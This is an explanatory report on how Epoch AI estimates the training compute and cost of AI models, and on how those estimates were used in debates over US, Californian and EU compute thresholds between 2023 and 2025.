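# Epoch AI's compute and cost estimates in US, EU and UK policy debates, 2023 to 2025

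## How does Epoch AI estimate what it takes to train a model?

Epoch AI is a non-profit research organisation that collects data on artificial intelligence. Its best-known work is a set of estimates of how much computation, and how much money, developers spend on training AI models. Training is the stage at which a model learns: computers run a large body of data through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. The usual unit for this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one addition or one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these steps. (FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, is a speed, and the two are easy to confuse.)

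Between 2023 and 2025, this total became a basis for regulation. The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and US rules set a threshold of 10^26. Erben, Negele and colleagues argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025) that the measure is attractive partly because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because it tracks both capability and cost, if imperfectly. But developers seldom publish it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on disclosure in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and found that training compute was among the topics they were least open about. AI21 Labs, which had given a figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024, gave none a year later. Anyone who wants to know which models exceed a legal threshold therefore has to estimate their training compute or use someone else's estimate.

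### The database

Epoch started in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting figures from machine-learning papers, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. It became an organisation in April 2022, after the group's paper on compute trends did well. The database behind that paper has since grown to 3,731 models, according to Epoch AI's *Records*.

Epoch AI's database includes only reliably documented learning systems that were actually trained. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* defines a smaller group of "notable" models as those that advanced the state of the art, have more than 5,000 citations, have more than a million monthly users, cost more than $1 million to train (or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, if that is higher), or were historically important. Epoch's staff can also add models at their discretion. The boundary is less firm than these criteria suggest, because the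 database's overview page sets the citation threshold at 1,000.

Gaps in the database matter more for policy than its criteria do. Epoch AI has a training compute figure for only 38% of the models in it and a cost figure for 6%. The database omits models that companies have never revealed, and its coverage is less complete below the largest systems. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 known models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 counted as notable. A count of notable models will therefore fall well short of the true number above a low threshold, but should be more complete near the top of the range.

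Epoch uses "training compute" to mean the compute for the final training run, not the experiments and failed attempts that came before it. Its documentation is not quite consistent about fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. One page gives fine-tuning a separate column, and another defines the total as pre-training plus fine-tuning. For most models of this period the difference is probably small compared with the other errors, but a legal definition has to specify whether fine-tuning counts.

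### Counting the arithmetic

Epoch has two main methods. The first works from the design of the model and needs only two inputs.

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model performs a forward pass, in which it multiplies its inputs by its parameters and adds up the results. That comes to one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Then comes the backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the error. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, this takes two calculations for every layer of the network, one for the layer's own parameters and one for the error signal that goes back to the layer before. Each is about as large as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds another 4 FLOP per parameter. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

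training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" accounts for mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only part of the network. The remaining parameters add no computation for that token.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good test, because Meta published the details. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

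6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The shortcut ignores most of the computation needed for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others. That computation grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues made a detailed count that includes it and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6% from the simple figure. The gap is small because Meta trained mostly on passages of around 8,000 tokens, with only about 5% of the training on very long ones. If developers trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more, the simple formula would undercount by much more.

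### Working back from the chips

The second method ignores the model's design and looks at the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Manufacturers publish each chip's peak speed, which is higher for shorter, less precise number formats. Utilisation is the share of that peak which the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

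Epoch's entry for Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model, shows both methods. The first method, using 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The second uses the 1,720,320 hours of chip time that Meta reported on Nvidia's A100, which has a peak of about 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, that gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B, the second method can be run in reverse to find the training time. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's later H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is a believable length for a run of this size.

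Epoch prefers to count operations when it has the information for both methods, because the other method depends on utilisation, which is often a guess. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of 2 even when some inputs are guesses. This is useful evidence but not an outside audit, because two of the study's four authors, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, belonged to Epoch's founding team, and the comparison uses Epoch's data.

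### Models whose makers disclose nothing

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, did not give the model's parameter count, hardware or training compute. Epoch currently estimates the compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run, though the evidence for both is second-hand. Press and analyst reports put the hardware at about 25,000 A100s. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses a training time of 90 to 100 days. With utilisation of 30% to 50%, these figures give between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's estimate is towards the low end of that range and corresponds to utilisation of about a third.

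An unconfirmed leak, reposted on a web page titled *GPT-4*, allows a partial check of the estimate based on the chip count. It describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 280 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. With those figures, the first formula gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to that estimate. But the leak and the chip count probably come from the same reporting, so the match shows that the reported figures are consistent, not that they are correct. The estimate would still be wrong if the reported chip count were wrong.

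For some models there are not even leaks, so Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. Its researchers plot the scores of models with known compute on one benchmark against that compute and fit an S-shaped curve. They use the curve to estimate how much compute would produce the undisclosed model's score, repeat this for other benchmarks and take the median. Epoch's figures for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25) come from this method. To test the method, the researchers hid the known compute of some models and tried to estimate it, and the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

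Even when it is accurate, this last method is an awkward basis for applying a compute threshold, because it infers compute from capability, and legislators chose compute as a stand-in for capability. The method would overestimate the compute used by a developer that found a more efficient way to train. Epoch tries to limit this problem by fitting only to models of similar efficiency. It does not use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend partly on how much computation they use when answering.

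### How large the errors are

In 2023 Epoch said it expected most of its estimates to be accurate within a factor of 2, and those for recent models with undisclosed details, such as GPT-4, within a factor of 5. Even an error of a factor of 5 is tolerable when models differ by factors of thousands, and the estimates are still accurate enough to draw a trend line over a decade.

A margin of error of a factor of 5 in either direction matters more when an estimate is near a legal threshold. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the true figure could be anywhere from 4.2 × 10^24 to just over 10^26. That range includes both the European threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26. If a developer has not disclosed a model's training compute, the estimate would have to be above 5 × 10^25 for the whole range to exceed the European threshold. Epoch acknowledges this difficulty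 in its own lists, which place 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and name 22 more that it believed were below that level but could not rule out.

Since June 2024, Epoch AI has defined the database's confidence labels as 90% intervals. "Confident" estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within about 31. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, that would allow GPT-4 up to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Grok 4, which came out more than two years later and which Epoch lists as the largest known training run. Nobody seems to believe GPT-4 used that much compute. The label describes a type of evidence, and the older factor of 5 is probably closer to the researchers' actual uncertainty about GPT-4.

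### From operations to dollars

Epoch's first full treatment of cost was a 2023 report by its researcher Ben Cottier, which estimated the price of the computing in major training runs between 2009 and 2022. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) later produced more careful estimates in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. Their preferred method treats chips as something a developer buys and still owns after training. They estimate the cost of the chips, servers and networking, assume that this hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear, and count only the value lost during the training run. Then they add the cost of electricity. By this method, they estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million.

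The GPT-4 figure looks low because it includes only the share of the hardware's value used up during training. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. If the chips were about two years old when training began, they had already lost nearly half their value, and a 95-day run would use up about 8% of the remainder, or some $35 million before electricity. The cost estimate for Gemini Ultra is even lower, although Epoch estimates that it used more than twice as much compute. This is because Google makes its own chips and does not pay another firm's markup. Google has never sold those chips, so their price is also an estimate.

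A simpler method multiplies the hours of chip time by the price of renting the same chips from a cloud provider. Its estimates are about twice as high on average, and Cottier and colleagues expect it to overstate the cost for large developers, who own their hardware or negotiate private deals. The researchers also tried to estimate the full development cost of four models, including experiments and staff. Staff pay, including share awards, made up 29% to 49% of the total. None of their methods includes the cost of the data centre building or of buying training data.

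Published figures for the cost of GPT-4 differ by a factor of 20, mostly because Epoch and others counted different things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure, but Wikipedia's *GPT-4* does not record him explaining what it covered. *Report on Frontier Model Training* started from leaks about OpenAI's total spending and from the sums the company had raised.

| What the figure covers | GPT-4 | Source |
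|---|---|---|
| Hardware value used up in the final run, plus electricity | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Hardware value used up over the whole of development, without staff | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| "Cost of training", scope not stated | over $100 million | Altman, in Wikipedia |
| Total cost, inferred from spending and investment | $500 million | *Report on Frontier Model Training* |
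| Buying the training hardware outright | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

The cost of reaching the thresholds can be estimated in the same way. An H100 with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation, performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. Reaching 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, which Epoch AI treats as the going rate. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as much, about $140 million. With the cheapest plausible assumptions (50% utilisation, $1.50 an hour), the two figures fall to $8 million and $83 million. With the most expensive (30%, $3), they rise to $28 million and $280 million. These figures cover only rented computing for the final run. Epoch found in 2023 that the computing speed a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so the cost of reaching a fixed FLOP threshold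 falls every year.

### Who pays for the estimates

Most of Epoch AI's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, totaling about $48 million. Nearly $22 million of that had arrived by the end of April 2025. All the other donations with a stated amount total a little over $2 million.

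Epoch also sells its services, and some of the buyers have an interest in what it publishes. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which mostly pay it to build or run tests of AI models. Government clients include the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, in 2026, the EU's AI Office. Epoch gives no prices for this work. It says it seeks full editorial independence over anything publishable and discloses any industry sponsorship of its research. It also holds semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio.

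Epoch says that it does not lobby or make policy recommendations, but that it may point out consequences. It gives the example of publishing an estimate of how many developers a compute threshold would affect, and adding that keeping the scope limited would mean raising the threshold. It is debatable whether a legislator would take that as neutral arithmetic or as advice. The founders wrote in Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* that they wanted to "enable better governance" during the transition to advanced AI. That doesn't commit them to any particular rule, but it suggests they hoped from the start that people in government would read their work.

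## How were the estimates used in the United States?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, describes it as the first real example of a compute threshold. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. The secretary was to define which models this covered, and until then the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences, such as those of DNA and proteins.

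A company above the threshold had to report its current and planned training, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how the company protected them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. It didn't need permission to train or release a model. The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make cloud companies report foreign customers who rented their machines for training runs of this size.

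Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for a training run, so the two thresholds are reasonably consistent.

The biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP is a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At the rental prices used earlier, reaching the general threshold costs about $140 million, so it was only going to affect a few rich companies. Reaching the biological threshold costs about $140,000, which a university laboratory could afford, so this threshold could affect academic researchers.

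### Did 10^26 come from Epoch's data?

No public record shows that Epoch AI's estimates influenced the compute thresholds in Executive Order 14110. The order gives no source for either threshold, and the officials who drafted it could have arrived at 10^26 in several ways.

The best evidence for a connection is a paper that Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023, less than four months before the order. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes a simple way a law might identify models that could turn out to be dangerous, which is to cover any foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) above some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP. It later suggests exempting models below "(say)" the same number, so that small and academic developers would know they were exempt. The paper gives no definite recommendation.

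A footnote in the same paper combines Epoch's cost estimate for GPT-4 with a second source on the price of computing to calculate that 10^26 FLOP would cost close to $100 million or more. The paper also charts training compute over time, using data that Epoch's founders had collected. It doesn't derive the 10^26 figure from either the cost estimate or the training compute data.

Anderljung and colleagues favored compute thresholds partly because a developer who can afford enough computing to reach one can probably also afford to comply with regulation. They also wrote that no broadly capable model yet seemed to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which would be a reason to set the threshold above GPT-4. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the next power of ten is 10^26. But they didn't spell out that reasoning, and it is only a guess that the White House followed it.

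Even if officials did choose the first round number above GPT-4's training compute, they wouldn't have needed Epoch's estimate, because they could have asked OpenAI or relied on rumours. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold "arbitrary" and compared it with a rumoured figure for GPT-4 of roughly 2 × 10^25, almost the same as Epoch's estimate.

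Epoch AI doesn't seem to have claimed credit for the number. In its review of 2023, it announced "a direct impact on government policies", but the government bodies it named as partners were British and European. For the United States, it described an analysis it wrote after the order was issued and a plan to develop relations with the government. This is weak evidence that officials didn't use Epoch's data, because they can use a public database without telling anyone. But Epoch was citing its influence to raise money, so it would have had good reason to mention any such use.

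### Which models were above the lines?

After the order was issued, Epoch's data helped people work out which models it covered. Will Henshall's TIME article *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023) charted Epoch's estimates against the 10^26 threshold, and the existing models were all below it.

That was probably correct, though less certain than a dot on a chart suggests. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is a little over a fifth of the threshold, and Epoch allowed for a factor-of-5 error, so the model could have slightly exceeded the threshold. The chart was good evidence that the order covered few or no existing models, but weaker evidence about any particular one.

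The gap also looked likely to close soon. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research showing that the compute used for leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, developers would have gone from GPT-4's level to 10^26 in about a year, but it took almost two. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch's data is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, the month after President Donald Trump revoked the order.

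According to Epoch's data, no released model exceeded the general threshold while the order was in force. But the order also covered planned and ongoing training, so a database of released models is a poor guide to whether companies had anything to report. The Commerce Department sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024, and Grok-3's training very likely started before the order was revoked.

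Epoch AI looked at models trained on biological data and found one already above the order's biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP. It was a protein language model, which learns patterns in sequences of amino acids. Epoch also found that the order was unclear about general models later fine-tuned on biological data and about models trained on a mixture of biological and other data.

The mixture can produce awkward results. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B. If 1% of that had gone on biological sequences, the biological part alone would have come to 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost four times the lower threshold. But the training data would not have been "primarily" biological, so the model would have escaped that threshold as well as the higher one. A specialised model trained with a third as much biological computation would have had to be reported. Better estimates of total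 compute can't fix this, because the order doesn't count biological computation separately.

### The Commerce Department's use of Epoch

The clearest official use of Epoch's work in the United States is in a footnote to a proposed rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. The rule would have made the order's reporting duty quarterly. Companies would have had to notify BIS if they had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. BIS left biological models for a separate survey.

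American agencies have to consider whether a new rule will hurt small businesses. An agency can skip the detailed analysis if it certifies that the rule won't have a significant effect on a substantial number of them. BIS made that certification, arguing that only well-resourced technology companies could reach the thresholds and that the 10^26 threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It cited *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, an April 2024 Epoch article, for the second claim.

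BIS took the 10^26 threshold from the executive order and cited Epoch only to describe the threshold's implications for small firms. It didn't quote any of Epoch's compute figures or use Epoch to argue that 10^26 was the right threshold.

The evidence was strong enough for that narrow purpose. Epoch's estimates for individual models may be off several-fold, but the models anywhere near 10^26 FLOP belonged to companies like Google and OpenAI. The cost estimates support the same conclusion. BIS used a definition of a small business that capped annual revenue at $47 million, and renting enough computing for 10^26 FLOP costs about $83 million even on the cheapest assumptions used earlier. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds for models or clusters.

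BIS relied on Epoch's website even though it had already run its own compulsory survey of companies. The Defense Production Act, which BIS used for the survey, generally forbids publishing what companies report, so BIS probably needed a public source for a public document. If so, Epoch was useful to the government partly because anyone could check its data.

BIS also specified in the proposal that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, the convention behind Epoch's formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A company that counted the pair as one would have reported half the compute. The proposal's definition of training included fine-tuning, while Epoch's documentation is inconsistent about whether to include it. For a model close to the reporting threshold, Epoch's total could therefore have differed from the legal total even if Epoch had known every detail of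 the training run.

Trump revoked the order behind the rule before BIS finished it, but BIS also used the 10^26 threshold in another rule. On 13 January 2025, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains, BIS announced that exporters would need a licence for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Closed models are those whose developers keep the weights private. In Epoch's data, no model released by the day of the announcement exceeded that threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS later said it would rescind this second rule and told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to start on 15 May 2025.

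### Congress

In Congress, Epoch AI's work seems to have served mostly as background on where AI was heading. Epoch's *2024 Impact Report* records that the Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress non-partisan economic and budget analysis, discussed Epoch's research on whether developers could keep increasing training compute until 2030. Epoch had examined four possible bottlenecks: electric power, chip supply, data supply, and the delays when very many chips work on one model. It concluded that growth could quite likely continue, and that the largest training runs would come to use about 10,000 times as much compute.

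The forecast level of ten thousand times GPT-4's compute is about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 2,000 times the order's limit. If the trend held, a threshold set above every model in 2023 would be far below the leading models by 2030. But Epoch's research was about whether the growth was possible, which matters to a budget office regardless of thresholds because power stations, chip factories and productivity all affect the economy. The Congressional Budget Office's mention of the research is therefore evidence of Epoch's standing as a forecaster, but it shouldn't count as support for any particular threshold.

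According to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026), its staff also briefed members of Congress at an AI conference run by the Aspen Institute, a non-profit that hosts policy discussions, and separately briefed congressional staff. Epoch lists these briefings among its unpaid work. Such briefings show that Epoch had access to Congress, but it is hard to trace any vote or bill to one.

Some of the influence probably came through other people's writing. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Epoch that its work on reasoning models had helped with policy reports. Anderljung called Epoch one of the organisations whose work he cites most often. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, another research group, reported hearing people in federal policy circles praise Epoch as free of "motivated reasoning". Epoch chose these testimonials itself,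 so they don't show how common such views are. They do suggest how a legislator could come to rely on an Epoch figure without reading Epoch's own work.

### California's SB 1047

The most contested US debate over compute thresholds took place in California. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. According to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, the bill used the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order but covered only models that also cost at least $100 million.

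Both numbers appear in the *Frontier AI Regulation* footnote, where Anderljung and colleagues used Epoch's estimate to price 10^26 FLOP. No evidence shows that the bill's $100 million figure came from that footnote. It could also have come from Sam Altman, who had already said publicly that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, or have been chosen as a round number for a very expensive model.

Under the second test, whether SB 1047 applied could have depended on how the cost of training was calculated. The bill used average cloud prices at the start of training, which is close to the simpler of the two methods described earlier. At those prices, 10^26 FLOP comes to about $140 million, enough for the bill to apply. This method gives results about twice as high, on average, as counting only the value a company's own chips lose during training. Calculated that way, which is also valid, the same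 run might cost around $70 million, and the bill wouldn't apply.

The cost test would also have changed the bill's scope over time. Epoch found that a dollar buys twice as much computing about every 2.1 years. If cloud prices followed that trend, the cost of 10^26 FLOP would fall from $140 million to $100 million in roughly a year, and from then on the cost test would determine which models were covered. After about four years, 10^26 FLOP would cost only $35 million, and $100 million would buy almost 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Much smaller companies could then afford to reach the compute threshold, but the bill would not cover models that cost less than $100 million.

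The bill also had a rule for adapting someone else's model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, while lighter changes would have left it as a derivative of the old one. This threshold is higher than Epoch's estimate for all of GPT-4's training, so a small company customising a large model would have been far below it.

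Supporters could therefore make a good case that the bill would spare start-ups and universities. KSL reported in 2024 that no publicly available model met California's test, which outsiders could know only from estimates. The people who wrote such rules admitted that the thresholds were imperfect, but defended them as a starting point for separating the best existing models from a more powerful next generation.

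Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, objected to the 10^26 threshold itself. He asked on a podcast what would happen if a model had to be that large to "cure cancer". The bill wouldn't have banned such a model, but his objection has some force as an argument about the cost and legal risk of the extra duties. A model built for medical research can use as much compute as one that helps people attack computer networks, so even exact compute figures wouldn't help a regulator tell them apart.

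California's legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Estimates like Epoch's could help both sides predict which companies the bill would affect, but they couldn't show whether those companies' models were the dangerous ones. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, also use 10^26 operations to define the models they cover.

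## How were the estimates used to interpret and challenge the EU threshold?

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the American one. Article 51 of the AI Act applies it to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Such a model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure before a model exists, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is above the threshold.

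As Erben and colleagues explain, the developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Article 52(2) lets a developer dispute the presumption by arguing that a particular model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. Erben and colleagues think a developer knows its total compute when it commits its chips to the final run, between a few days and two weeks before training starts. At that point there is no model to test, so the developer can do little more to support its argument than compare its plans with existing models.

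The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP under Article 51(1)(b) if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51(3) provides for updating the threshold as technology develops.

### Where 10^25 came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added one. They agreed on the final law in December 2023. The negotiators don't seem to have published their reasons for choosing 10^25 as the threshold.

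Erben and colleagues write that the threshold was "likely" meant to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. They wrote this for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, which had advised on the Act since 2020. Because even they had to guess, in a study edited by JRC staff, outsiders should be cautious about any confident account of the number's origin.

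The guess fits the data. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch's database to count four models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023. GPT-4, at about twice the EU threshold, was one of the least compute-intensive models it would cover. The EU threshold was the power of ten just below GPT-4's compute, while the US had earlier chosen the one just above it, 10^26 FLOP.

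Epoch's review of 2023 mentions consultations with the JRC that year, so its figures could have reached the negotiators. But the best-documented cooperation came too late to shape the threshold. The JRC's editors say the JRC began an internal study with two outside experts after the December deal. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, was almost certainly one of them, since he and the two JRC editors are three of the resulting report's four authors. Earlier conversations may have mattered, but nobody has published evidence that they led to the threshold.

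### What counts towards the total

Epoch's estimates are hard to apply to the Act's threshold because the Act refers to "cumulative" compute. Epoch's totals cover the final training run, but Recital 111, a passage that explains the law's intent, refers more broadly to activities and methods meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment.

Erben and colleagues proposed counting computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only 10^11. A definition that covered only the training step would leave out more than 99% of the computation. The proposed rule includes the self-play because those games were useful mainly to the version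 of the system that produced them.

By the same reasoning, the rule excludes synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, because any developer could reuse it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the methods that improve capabilities, so their rule is hard to reconcile with the recital, although it is easier to apply.

Combined models raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and merges them into one mixture-of-experts model. The training adds up to 10^26 FLOP, but Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, at 10^25 FLOP. They admit that a developer could hide computation this way.

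The choice of estimation method can determine whether a model near the threshold is above it. The authors want developers to report two figures, one based on parameters and tokens and one based on chips, and to use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). In Epoch's data on 23 models, the two figures differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the first method gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the second gives 1.4 times as much, the second figure is above the 10^25 threshold, but the geometric mean is about 9.5 × 10^24, which is below it.

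Regulators could use the same methods to check what developers declare. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold between the declared figure and the estimate as evidence of non-compliance, and using benchmark scores to look for unreported training runs. This could expose a gross understatement, but it wouldn't catch a developer that understated its total by 30% to stay under the threshold, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2.

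### The advice to raise the threshold

The JRC study came out of a pool of 15 outside experts who advised on the Act between September 2024 and June 2025. It relies heavily on Epoch for the comparison of methods, evidence on how fast training compute was growing, and a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs went with better text prediction.

They also used Epoch's data to project how many models would be above 10^25 FLOP in August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across the three dates, their confidence intervals run from 25 to 2,007 models. Epoch had already counted about 30 such models in April 2025, so the count had passed the bottom of the range before the study came out. The top is many times higher than other forecasts from the same year. A range this wide is almost no help to a regulator deciding how many people to hire.

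The study's main recommendation doesn't depend much on that projection. The study argues that compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that a threshold of 10^25 would cover too many, including older models that probably pose no systemic risk. It recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. The reviews may matter more than the number, since the study says in a footnote that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

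Sevilla's name on this advice is awkward given Epoch's policy of making no recommendations. It does not formally breach that policy, because the study states that authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by an author's organisation. The JRC's editors add that the recommendations are not the Commission's position or their own. But few readers are likely to keep those distinctions in mind, and an official reading the study would find Epoch's director recommending 10^26 in a Commission publication, largely on the basis of Epoch's data.

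In a May 2025 report, Epoch AI concluded that regulators using a fixed threshold would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. It did not recommend either option.

### How many models would be above it?

Two forecasts from spring 2025 are more useful than the JRC projection. Both use Epoch's database of notable models, but they work in opposite directions.

Kumar and Manning start with the total compute available for AI, which they assume grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of past growth in training compute (6.3-fold) and another researcher's forecast of growth in total AI compute (3.4-fold), with the forecast given three times as much weight. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern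 of past years. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute. For each size, their program generates hypothetical models until that size's share is used up.

Epoch first projects the compute used in the largest training run, based on projected spending on the biggest computing cluster, the computing a dollar will buy and the length of a run. In its median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and the cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. Epoch then projects that the number of notable models released each year will grow 18% annually, and distributes their training compute below that of the largest run in roughly the pattern of 2010 to 2024.

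| By the end of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | over 200 |

The figures are cumulative medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch's are higher throughout, and the gap grows from three models to more than thirty, probably mainly because Kumar and Manning fix the total compute for training and cut its share from 2027. Epoch sets no such limit, but after checking how much electricity their projections implied, its researchers lowered projected spending on the largest cluster in 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

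Epoch's uncertainty about the future is larger than the gap between the two medians. If investment levels off and only one or two companies keep up, Epoch expects about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. If investment booms and spreads to more developers, it expects about 80.

Epoch tested its approach by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of new models above various thresholds in 2024. Its predictions were off by five models on average. Kumar and Manning report that their intervals contain every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this is weaker evidence because they fitted their model to data from 2017 to 2023. The two forecasts roughly agree, but both use the same database and Kumar and Manning thank Epoch's Ben Cottier for comments, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

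Under both forecasts, the 10^26 threshold recommended by the JRC study would cover roughly the intended 10 to 20 models for about a year and then cover too many. A threshold that moved with the largest training run would stay closer to the intended number. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a range of 6 to 35. Erben and colleagues considered a moving threshold but worried that developers couldn't plan around it and that leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose.

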